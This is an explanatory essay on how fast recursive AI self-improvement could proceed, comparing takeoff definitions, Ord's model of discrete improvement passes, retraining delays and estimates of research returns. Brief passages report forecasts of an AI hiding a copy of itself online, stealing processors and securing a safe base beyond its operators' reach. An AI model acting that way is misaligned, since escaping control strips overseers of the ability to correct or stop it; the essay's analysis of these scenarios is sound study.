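# How fast recursive self-improvement would run: seconds, days or years

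## What is being timed, and the range of answers

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, which then contribute more. AI companies already use their models for part of this research. Published estimates of how quickly the process could take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it range from minutes to centuries. Some of that range comes from disagreement about how research works, and a good deal of it comes from people timing different things.

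In one pass round the loop, a company's researchers might take a model that can write code and run experiments, and set it to look for training methods that need less computing power. After a few hundred small trial runs, the model finds a method that gets the same result with two-thirds of the computing power. The company trains its next model with that method, uses the saved computing power for a longer training run, and ends up with a more able system. The researchers then set the new system to look for the next improvement.

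*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists small examples of recursive self-improvement that have already happened: AI systems have found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, and helped write the code of their successors. AI systems can also contribute to self-improvement through chip design or through the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and act. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for all of these, whether humans still do nearly all the work or none of it, and whether the gains explode or soon fizzle out.

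The argument that such a loop could run away goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could presumably do the same, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

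Good's premises do not specify how long a machine needs to design its successor, how much better the successor is, or how much harder the next design will be. They are consistent with each design taking ten minutes or ten years.

The argument gives a length of time only when someone puts numbers in. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff did so in 1985 with a toy model that Ord retells. It assumes that computer speeds double in two years and that AI researchers running on those computers do the work of making them faster. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point speed in the model becomes infinite. The total depends entirely on the assumed length of the first doubling, so if that took two weeks, the whole process would take four weeks. Ord also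 points out that the model ignores the increasing labour and capital that chip progress has needed, and the limit on how quickly a factory can turn out a new generation of chips.

### Four quantities that go by the name of speed

*Generation time* is Ord's term for how long one pass round the loop takes. *Doubling time* is how long a chosen measure of capability or efficiency takes to double, and it depends on both the length of each pass and the gain from it. A loop that doubles the measure in a one-second pass has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in a two-second pass.

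The *takeoff* is the whole period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It may contain many passes of self-improvement or only a few, and its length means little until someone says where it starts and ends.

Another thing to time is how long the outside world takes to change, which can be much longer than the AI takes to improve. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of written comments and conversation, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of vaccines. He says people can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the wait is bureaucracy, so an AI that did the design in an hour would hardly bring the vaccine forward. Economic output is one measure of change in the outside world. Another is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year.

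A hypothetical timeline shows how much these quantities can differ. On 1 January 2030, AI systems do a fifth of the research at a leading laboratory. On 1 January 2033, they do all of it, about as well as the human staff did. From then on, each pass takes eight days and makes the AI four times as efficient. After five passes, on 10 February, it is about a thousand times as efficient as it was on 1 January, which we assume puts it far beyond human ability. Factories, regulators and customers take longer to adjust, so world output first doubles within a single year in 2035.

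After New Year 2033, the generation time is eight days and the doubling time is four days, since each generation is a quadrupling, or two doublings. Observers can correctly report different lengths for the same takeoff, depending on what they time. It lasts forty days if the clock starts when AI matches the human staff, a little over three years if it starts when AI does a fifth of the research, and at least five years if they watch the economy instead.

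People also confuse the length of the takeoff with how soon human-level AI will arrive. Tomasik (2014), in *Predictions of AGI Takeoff Speed vs. Years Worked in Commercial Software*, plotted the views of well-known forecasters and warned that takeoff should be timed from the arrival of human-level AI. Yet Elon Musk expected human-level AI within a few years and worried about what would follow, and Tomasik, lacking better evidence, inferred from this that Musk expected a hard (very fast) takeoff. A fast takeoff could also follow a late arrival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, by Tomasik's account, thought human-level AI might be as much as a century away and that superhuman AI would probably follow soon after it.

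### The proposals

Bostrom's classification, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the usual reference point. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets it out. Bostrom measures the time from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not exclude a slow one.

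Bostrom places a "crossover" between the start and finish of a takeoff. After this point, the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. A system can be useful to its makers and still be far from crossover. The guide's hypothetical example is Google making its search 10% faster. If staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time, and the feedback is negligible. Measuring takeoff from crossover would usually give a shorter time than measuring it from Bostrom's starting point.

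Other writers define the categories differently. The LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* defines a hard takeoff as one that takes "minutes, days, or months", so a three-month takeoff is hard by that definition and moderate by Bostrom's.

Ben Goertzel, a researcher in artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human range), proposed a middle case in *Semihard Takeoff* (2014). He doubted that an AI would go from subhuman to superhuman in five minutes, partly because the people running it would probably notice it ordering hardware or using the network strangely. He thought it far more likely that an AI would take a few years to go from slightly below human level to massively superhuman, with people and institutions involved throughout. Companies and governments would push to use the system because it was useful, and it might earn enough on financial markets to buy itself a safe base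 in a small country. He added that even five years from toddler to adult level, and five more to superhuman, would be a "FOOM" on the scale of human history. Afifi-Sabet's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* later quoted him giving much the same figure, "within a few years" of human-level AGI.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on a shared blog in 2008, expects slower change. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander summarises Hanson's view as decades or centuries of gradual change. In a remark quoted on the wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, Hanson accepted that an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's, and said the dispute was over how fast one AI system would grow relative to everyone else.

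The best-known disagreement about takeoff is between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky, who founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects AI to pass a critical point and then improve itself very suddenly, which he calls "foom". Christiano worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and then founded the Alignment Research Center. He thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but expects several years of visibly faster growth first. According to Alexander, Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

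Christiano set out this position in an essay, *Takeoff speeds*, on 24 February 2018. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay in a chat channel and then debated it with Christiano. MIRI (2021) published the transcript on 22 November.

Christiano defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise, the takeoff is fast. The test is attractive because anyone with output figures can apply it, including to the past. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looks for any past doubling that was not preceded by one at most four times as long. It finds two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture.

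Yudkowsky's figures are less definite. In the 2008 debate he said that "fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He also told Hanson that his argument would still hold if a foom lasted two years, and that it might first take "some number of years" to bring an AI to the critical point. In his post *Hard Takeoff*, from the same year, he declines to predict the course of events in numbers. Alexander's summary allows anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring.

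More recent estimates tend to state their end points. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, as Alexander describes it in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, gives about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and clearly superhuman AI within a year after that. By 2026, a common form of the fast view was that AI becomes vastly superhuman within months of fully automating AI research, while physical technology barely changes until the end. The corresponding slow view was that the self-improvement loop has to include chip factories and the rest of the physical supply chain, and that the world becomes unrecognisable some years after AI automates science.

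"Not stated" marks an entry with no usable start point, end point or length.

| Author | Year | Start point | End point | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | First ultraintelligent machine | Human intelligence far behind | Not stated |
| Solomonoff, retold by Ord | 1985 | AI does the work of speeding up computers | Infinite speed, in the model | 4 years, if the first doubling takes 2 |
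| Yudkowsky | 2008 | Not stated ("some point" in AI development) | AI far smarter than anything else | Weeks or hours |
| Yudkowsky, to Hanson | 2008 | AI can strongly improve itself | Near the limits of its hardware | 2 years would still fit the argument |
| Hanson, in Alexander's account | 2008 debate | Not stated | Not stated | Decades or centuries |
| Bostrom, fast | 2014 | Human-level AI | Radical superintelligence | Minutes to days |
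| Bostrom, moderate | 2014 | Human-level AI | Radical superintelligence | Months or years |
| Bostrom, slow | 2014 | Human-level AI | Radical superintelligence | Decades or centuries |
| Goertzel, *Semihard Takeoff* | 2014 | Slightly below human level | Massively superhuman | A few years |
| LessWrong Wiki, hard takeoff | Undated | Not stated | Not stated | Minutes, days or months |
| Christiano, slow takeoff | 2018 | Start of a four-year doubling of world output | Start of the first one-year doubling | At least 4 years |
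| Yudkowsky, in Yudkowsky and Christiano | 2021 | Not stated (economy growing 5% a year) | Everyone dead | 3 seconds |
| Davidson, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* | 2023 | AI can do 20% of jobs by value | Clearly superhuman AI | About 4 years |
| Fast view | Current in 2026 | AI fully automates AI research | Vastly superhuman AI | Months |
| Slow view | Current in 2026 | AI automates scientific research | Unrecognisable technology | Years |

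The three seconds in Yudkowsky's 2021 entry are the time in which people die, after a period of ordinary economic growth, not the time the AI needs to improve itself. Elsewhere in the same commentary, he describes an AI that rebuilds itself, hides a copy on the internet, steals processors and runs experiments before it reaches superintelligence, but he doesn't say how long this would take.

Writers also label the same speed differently. A takeoff of two years from human level is moderate for Bostrom and close to Goertzel's semihard case, and Yudkowsky would still count it as foom. Christiano's "slow" takeoff could finish within a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. Davidson's forecast is four years if measured from when AI can do 20% of jobs, or one year if measured from when it can do all of them.

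Yudkowsky and Christiano differ less over the number of years than one might expect, and *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* expresses doubt that clock time is their real disagreement. According to the page, both expect an intelligence explosion, but only Christiano expects AI to change the world significantly before it crosses the critical threshold. Whether anyone can see the process matters as much as how long it takes. Hanson wrote in 2008 that if a two-year foom became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

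## How long one pass round the loop takes

AI can help improve itself through several loops, and some take millions of times as long as others. According to Ord, it takes seconds to redesign an agent's harness, months to design a better way to train models, and decades to develop a successor to EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the circuits of the most advanced chips.

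| What the AI helps to improve | Rough length of a pass | What fills the time |
|---|---|---|
| The harness: prompts, tools and control code | Seconds to hours | Test tasks that show how the current version performs |
| The model's weights, by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | Hours to weeks | Producing and grading practice attempts, then adjusting the weights |
| The model, by a full training run | Months | Trial experiments, then the run itself |
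| The design of chips for existing factories | A year or more | Design, checking, manufacture and installation |
| The equipment that makes chips | Years to decades | Physical research, prototypes and new factories |

The entries for fine-tuning and chip design are especially rough, because the time depends so much on the size of the job.

A pass that includes a full training run takes longer than the run itself. Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff model, estimated in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that training a leading model takes about three months and that leading models come one to two years apart. Before the final run, companies try out ideas at various scales, generate synthetic training data, and train whole models that they never release, according to Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account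 for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). AI researchers could speed up much of this work without shortening the final run.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a company would gain more by waiting for better algorithms and chips. On the current trend, companies would reach that limit around 2027. In a simple version of the calculation, the longest worthwhile run lasts as long as it takes for progress to make a day of computing about 2.7 times as productive. Epoch AI's central figures are threefold progress a year in algorithms and 1.35-fold in what a dollar of hardware can do, which together give a limit of 8.6 months. If algorithms instead doubled in efficiency every month,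 the limit would fall to about six weeks.

### Why the shortest loops are likely to run out of gains

An agent could rewrite its harness hundreds of times during a three-month training run. This loop would far outpace the others if every rewrite brought a steady improvement, but Ord doubts that would happen, because the harness is only a small part of what makes an AI good at AI research. An agent that keeps redesigning its own harness might make some progress, but he thinks it very unlikely to take off while its underlying model stays the same.

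Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, ran a loop of this kind. The agent started with a 49-line program. In each of five passes, it attempted 60 tasks, read the records of its attempts and rewrote the program, while the model's weights stayed frozen. Together the five passes usually took 9 to 14 hours, or roughly two to three hours each. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, the rewriting took only about six minutes a pass and attempting the tasks took nearly all the rest, so an AI that wrote code instantly would hardly have shortened the loop.

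GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on tasks held back for testing rose from 55.7% to 60.6%, averaged over three repeats of the experiment. This was about level with its 59.6% in Codex, the harness that OpenAI's engineers built. Almost all of the gain came from attempts that had previously crashed or run out of time, and the number of wrong answers did not fall. On one benchmark of research questions, the original program crashed on 65 of 100 tasks because it fed the model more text than the model could take in. The rewritten program truncated long outputs and the score rose from 34% to 90%, but an agent can fix a given fault only once.

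Another model in Xu's experiment, GLM-5.3, got more than half of its gain by turning wrong answers into right ones, so a better harness can do more than prevent crashes. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, made its own harness worse and finished nine points below where it started. It had programmed the harness to delete old parts of the conversation, including information it needed. When its attempts then took longer, it treated this as useless repetition and deleted even more. Xu's loop accepted any new version that ran, without checking whether it scored better than the old one. Such a check would have caught the mistake but made every pass longer.

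Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, tested a frozen model on text-based games and let it rewrite both its harness and the procedure for improving the harness. Scores rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on four sets of moderately difficult games. On the hardest game, which was beyond the model's ability, rewriting did not raise the score.

These results fit Ord's expectation, although a few passes from a crude starting point cannot show where the gains would end. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution. Frozen weights plausibly limit what any harness can achieve, but that limit might be far away. As long as rewriting keeps widening the range of programs the system can build, its gains need not level off predictably. A developer can also switch to a slower loop when the quick one stops producing gains. The system in *SIA* (2026) changes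 its harness until the changes stop helping, and then updates the model's weights.

### Ord's model of repeated passes

Earlier mathematical models mostly treated self-improvement as continuous, with every gain feeding back immediately. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote several. In his *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power, and knowledge makes them more powerful. If power rises in proportion to knowledge, both grow exponentially. If power rises with the square of knowledge, because computers become faster as well as more numerous, both reach infinity at a finite date.

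Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the boundary between these outcomes. If the rate of growth equals the current level raised to some power, the level reaches infinity in finite time for any power above 1. In the model's units, this happens at time 1 for a power of 2, time 10 for a power of 1.1, and time 100 for a power of 1.01. Only a narrow band of equations falls between exponential growth and this behaviour. One of them gives a double exponential, in which the exponent grows exponentially, so the level rises extremely fast but is finite at every date.

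Ord objects to continuous models because real loops take time. He compares these loops to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. A continuous model is good enough for steps that short, but it may not be when each step takes months and the question is whether growth can reach infinity.

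In his model, Aₙ is the system's capability after n passes and Tₙ is the generation time of the nth pass. The nth pass ends at time tₙ, which is the sum of all the generation times up to then:

tₙ = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ

Capability stays at Aₙ until the next pass ends, then jumps to Aₙ₊₁. On a graph this forms a staircase, where each step's width is the generation time and its height is the gain, Aₙ₊₁ − Aₙ.

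Ord proves that capability goes to infinity in finite time if, and only if, the generation times of an endless series of passes add up to a finite number and the gains add up to infinity. The proof is short:

- Suppose the generation times do not have a finite sum. Then only finitely many passes fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite gain, so capability is still finite on that date.
- Suppose the gains do not add up to infinity. Then capability does not grow without bound, however many passes there are.
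- Suppose both conditions hold. Then infinitely many passes fit in before a finite date, and their gains carry capability past every finite level by that date.

Capability reaches infinity by a finite date only if the passes take a finite total time and the gains add up without limit. Exceeding one condition does not make up for missing the other. Suppose the passes take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter, and so on. Their total length has no limit, because the third and fourth passes together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the eight after that, and so on. Capability therefore stays finite at every date, even if each pass multiplies it by an enormous number. If the lengths shrink slightly faster, so that the nth pass takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite. Gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on are then enough to reach infinity.

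Ord therefore insists on measuring generation time separately from doubling time. If every pass takes a year but each multiplies capability by much more than the last, doubling time falls towards zero and growth is faster than exponential, yet capability never becomes infinite. Some measure of AI could rise by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that, and continue this way indefinitely without reaching infinity, though an observer might easily think it was heading there. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining (the main training run) and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

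### The halving series, with and without a floor

In Ord's version of Solomonoff's example, the first pass takes two years, and each pass doubles computer speed and takes half as long as the one before. Each pass takes half of the time left before the four-year mark, so infinitely many passes fit into four years. Because speed doubles each time, the total gain is also infinite, and the example meets both of Ord's conditions.

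Now suppose a factory needs at least three months to make faster computers, however quickly the researchers think. The first four passes take as long as before, but every pass from the fifth onwards takes three months.

| Pass | Speed afterwards | Length without a floor | Years elapsed | Length with a three-month floor | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 2 years | 2 | 2 years | 2 |
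| 2 | 4× | 1 year | 3 | 1 year | 3 |
| 3 | 8× | 6 months | 3.5 | 6 months | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16× | 3 months | 3.75 | 3 months | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32× | 6½ weeks | 3.875 | 3 months | 4 |
| 9 | 512× | 3 days | 3.992 | 3 months | 5 |
| 13 | 8,192× | 4 hours | 3.9995 | 3 months | 6 |

With the floor, speed never becomes infinite, and growth settles into an exponential, with speed rising sixteenfold every year. The difference might be modest for anyone living through it, since a thousandfold increase takes just under four years without the floor and five and a quarter with it. If the multiplier also grew with each pass, growth would stay faster than exponential even with the floor, though speed would still be finite at every date. Ord thinks this kind of growth is much easier to achieve than growth that reaches infinity in a finite time.

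Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing was halving every four years, and that it would halve every two years once artificial computer scientists had doubled the size of the field. He also assumed that someone spends a fixed sum each year on adding more of them. If a year's spending could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human computer science community, growth in his model becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years.

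Solomonoff forecast that the artificial community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He did not expect a real infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he knew that cheaper computing had depended on a series of radically new technologies.

### Four phases of an explosion

Ord thinks a floor on generation time is likely in practice. AI might shorten any of the loops by a large factor, but each seems to need some minimum time for an improvement to happen. If every pass also multiplies capability by about the same factor, he expects an explosion to go through four phases:

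1. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at the human pace.
2. AI takes over more and more of the research. Generation time falls, so growth speeds up.
3. AI does all the research, and passes can get no shorter. Growth is exponential again, at a much faster machine pace.
4. The system approaches some ceiling, and growth levels off.

The ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence. Even the best possible neural network might make poor use of the available computing power, and training data lacks much of what people know but never write down. The third phase also assumes that each pass multiplies capability by a fixed factor. If each pass added a fixed amount instead, growth with a floor on the time per pass would eventually become linear.

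In July 2026, Ord told Robert Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably won't ignite an intelligence explosion, but he does not think this makes it safe. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year, so a decade's worth of progress would improve them about 59,000-fold. A company six months ahead of its rivals would have the equivalent of a five-year lead.

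### Whether retraining blocks a fast loop

A new generation of AI has usually required a new training run, and a loop that includes retraining takes at least as long as the run does. Three-month runs would therefore seem to rule out an explosion lasting weeks. Davidson argues that companies can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. When a better algorithm halves the computing power that training needs, a company can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time.

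Davidson roughly estimates that, leaving retraining aside, software must double in efficiency five times before the pace of software progress itself doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. Retraining adds one more doubling, which the company uses entirely to halve the length of its training runs. With six doublings instead of five, acceleration takes about 20% longer. The slowdown is proportionally larger in more extreme scenarios. If a single doubling would have been enough to double the pace, retraining raises the number needed to two.

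Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, in which retraining causes a much longer delay. The model starts when AI can do all AI research. At that point, the current system has taken 100 days to train, and algorithms are doubling in efficiency about once a month, roughly ten times the pace of early 2025. The model runs until capability reaches infinity, which Davidson uses only as an end point because some other limit would intervene first. In the main case, this takes about 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it.

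| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, if the first run took 30 days | Months with retraining, if the first run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The bottom row also assumes a faster start, with software doubling every two weeks instead of every five or six. Davidson concludes from these results that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training runs still take three months when AI research becomes fully automatic. Finishing within ten months is much more plausible if companies have already cut training runs to a month or less.

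The two analyses reach different results because they assume different histories. In the spreadsheet, full automation arrives while training runs are still long. In the simpler analysis, companies have already been shortening their runs as progress sped up. The shorter runs seem more realistic if automation is gradual, because at the spreadsheet's starting pace of one doubling a month, a run of more than about six weeks would no longer be worthwhile. Waiting also doesn't explain the whole gap in the table, because the version with retraining divides its computing power equally between research and training, while the version without retraining uses all of it for research. However, the spreadsheet assumes continued training of the same system instead of starting from scratch each time, so it does not test the strictest form of the objection.

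Davidson and Tom Houlden later included retraining in a larger model, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They ran the model many times with different assumptions, and at least three years of AI progress happened within one year in 57% of runs with retraining and 56% without it. The difference is so small partly because retraining slows the acceleration in runs where progress speeds up, but softens the slowdown in runs where progress slows, since companies can then let training take longer again. The starting speeds in both versions already allowed for training time, so the comparison measures only how retraining changes the acceleration after that.

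All of this assumes that companies can keep making training runs shorter. To train a model in half the time, they have to spread the work across enough chips at once. Davidson accepts that if they can't, retraining could slow an explosion much more. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually. Each generation would then take at least that long, just as the factory sets a minimum in the worked example, but growth could still be very fast.

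Some improvements avoid the problem because they need no new training run. Davidson lists better prompting and tool use, more efficient ways of running a finished model, and perhaps fine-tuning, and thinks large gains from these could allow a very fast takeoff. The harness experiments are some evidence against relying on prompting and tool use, since their gains came largely from repairs or stopped at the limits of the model. A takeoff lasting only weeks would probably require companies to have already made their training runs very short, or to get much larger gains from fine-tuning finished models than harness rewriting has produced.

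## Whether each improvement makes the next one quicker

Short passes make progress fast but don't by themselves make it accelerate. After each improvement, the same chips can run more AI researchers or better ones, which shortens the search for the next improvement. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next one also takes more work. Progress speeds up only if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

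Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher, running on a fixed stock of chips, writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

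If the second doubling requires only three papers and the third four and a half, the second takes six weeks and the third takes five. If that pattern continues, efficiency in the model becomes infinite eight months after the start. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is when each doubling requires exactly twice as many papers as the last, because a workforce twice as large then finishes in the same time.

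### The growth equation

Economists have a standard equation for this contest. Ord traces it to Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to model how technology advances across a whole economy:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The rate of progress equals a constant, times research labour to the power λ, times the level of technology to the power 1−β.

- A is the level of technology. For AI, it usually stands for the efficiency of the software, meaning how much useful work the AI does with a given amount of computing power.
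- L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.
- λ measures how well extra researchers add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which economists call "fishing out".

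Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed number of human researchers, this rate falls as A grows. In Jones's account, technology has kept growing exponentially only because the population, and with it the number of researchers, has also grown exponentially.

AI changes the equation because better software also means more researchers. If AI does all the research, research labour is the amount of computing power, C, times the efficiency of the software:

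L = C × A

Putting this into the first equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β) as long as C stays fixed. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the chips run twice as many researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas have become harder to find. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the returns parameter r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, the growth rate falls over time.

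If research effort grows at a steady percentage rate, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. This makes it possible to estimate r while people still do the research.

Ord's paper uses the letter r for a different quantity, the exponent 1+λ−β. The threshold is 1 for both quantities, but their values are not interchangeable. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the returns parameter is 3 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

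Ord also points out that this models efficiency, not intelligence. Software twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers of the same ability, so he suggests calling the result a "labour explosion". He treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### Two cases with the same start

Suppose λ is 0.3. If β is 0.1, then λ−β is 0.2 and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If β is 0.5, then λ−β is −0.2 and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long.

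| Doublings completed | Gain in efficiency | Months if λ−β = 0.2 | Months if λ = β | Months if λ−β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4× | 5.6 | 6 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 32× | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | About 1,000× | 17 | 30 | 60 |
| 20 | About 1,000,000× | 22 | 60 | 303 |

In the accelerating case, efficiency becomes infinite after 23 months. A real loop could follow the curve that far only if the time per generation also shrank towards zero.

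An observer would struggle to tell the cases apart at first. The second doubling takes 3.4 months in the fading case and 2.6 months in the other. That 0.8-month difference is small compared with the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which has a 95% range of five to 14 months. The fading case also starts fast. Efficiency that triples each year doubles every 7.6 months, and each of the fading case's first seven doublings, which together take nearly three years, is quicker than that.

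The returns parameter, r, determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, the first doubling takes a month and the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. Here r is 3, as in the accelerating case above, but λ is 1. If researchers get in each other's way, λ is lower and the same r produces a much gentler acceleration.

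### Estimates of r

The best data available to Eth and Davidson came from Epoch AI's study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, efficiency in this field doubled about every nine months. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

Epoch AI's central estimates of r for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best allocation of resources), 1.6 for how much data AI systems need to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, though they give it little weight. They based it on the typical algorithm improving by 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year.

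They then raised their estimate because these studies leave out much of the progress in AI. Better fine-tuning and harnesses multiply the gains from better training, and new capabilities matter as well as lower costs. Each of these could plausibly double r, so they settled on a best guess of 1 to 4. They then cut this to about 0.5 to 2 because all the past progress took place while researchers' computing power was growing rapidly, and it would not be growing that way in a software intelligence explosion.

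The estimates have weaknesses beyond the adjustments. Counting researchers leaves out any change in their average quality. The image recognition study also measured the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the equation depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run after training.

Davidson and Houlden (whose simulations with and without retraining appear above) worked through the adjustments one at a time.

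| Step | Reason | r after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | Image recognition data | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Fine-tuning, prompting and harnesses bring further gains | 4 |
| Multiply by about 0.75 | Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers can no longer pick the easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
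| Subtract 0.5 | Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden use a median of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and put the chance that progress accelerates at about 60%. Their estimates depend heavily on judgement. For example, the first adjustment is a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggest multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. If the other steps stayed the same, using 1.7 would give a final estimate of about 1.0, which is the threshold, and using 2.5 would give 1.5.

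At an r of 1.2, acceleration would also be mild. Davidson and Houlden's central value for their equivalent of λ is 0.3, which makes each doubling only about 3% shorter than the last. If the first doubling took three months, ten doublings would take 26 months instead of 30. On these central figures, a very fast takeoff would come more from the jump in speed when AI first takes over the research than from any acceleration afterwards.

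Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made their own estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the ranges also extended below it. They called for experiments because they thought the available measures of research effort and progress were too poor for better statistics to settle the question.

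*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest estimate of the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort, and puts it close to 1. It counts both people and computing power as research effort, and assumes that both have roughly tripled each year at leading companies, as has algorithmic efficiency. The result depends on the measure of progress. One estimate cited in the paper has efficiency rising tenfold a year once all kinds of software improvement count, which would put the ratio at about 2.1. But research effort may recently have grown much faster than the paper assumes, which would lower the ratio. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

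Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop can already sustain an acceleration, while people still do part of the research. For this, they multiply three quantities:

1. How much algorithms improve in response to more research effort. This is the ratio they put at about 1.
2. How much research effort rises in response to more capable AI.
3. How much capability rises in response to better algorithms.

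Progress accelerates if the product is greater than 1. If AI did all the research and doubling its efficiency doubled research effort, the second and third quantities would multiply to 1, so progress would accelerate if r were greater than 1.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining results from many benchmarks into one score. On that scale, progress accelerates only if each additional point makes AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

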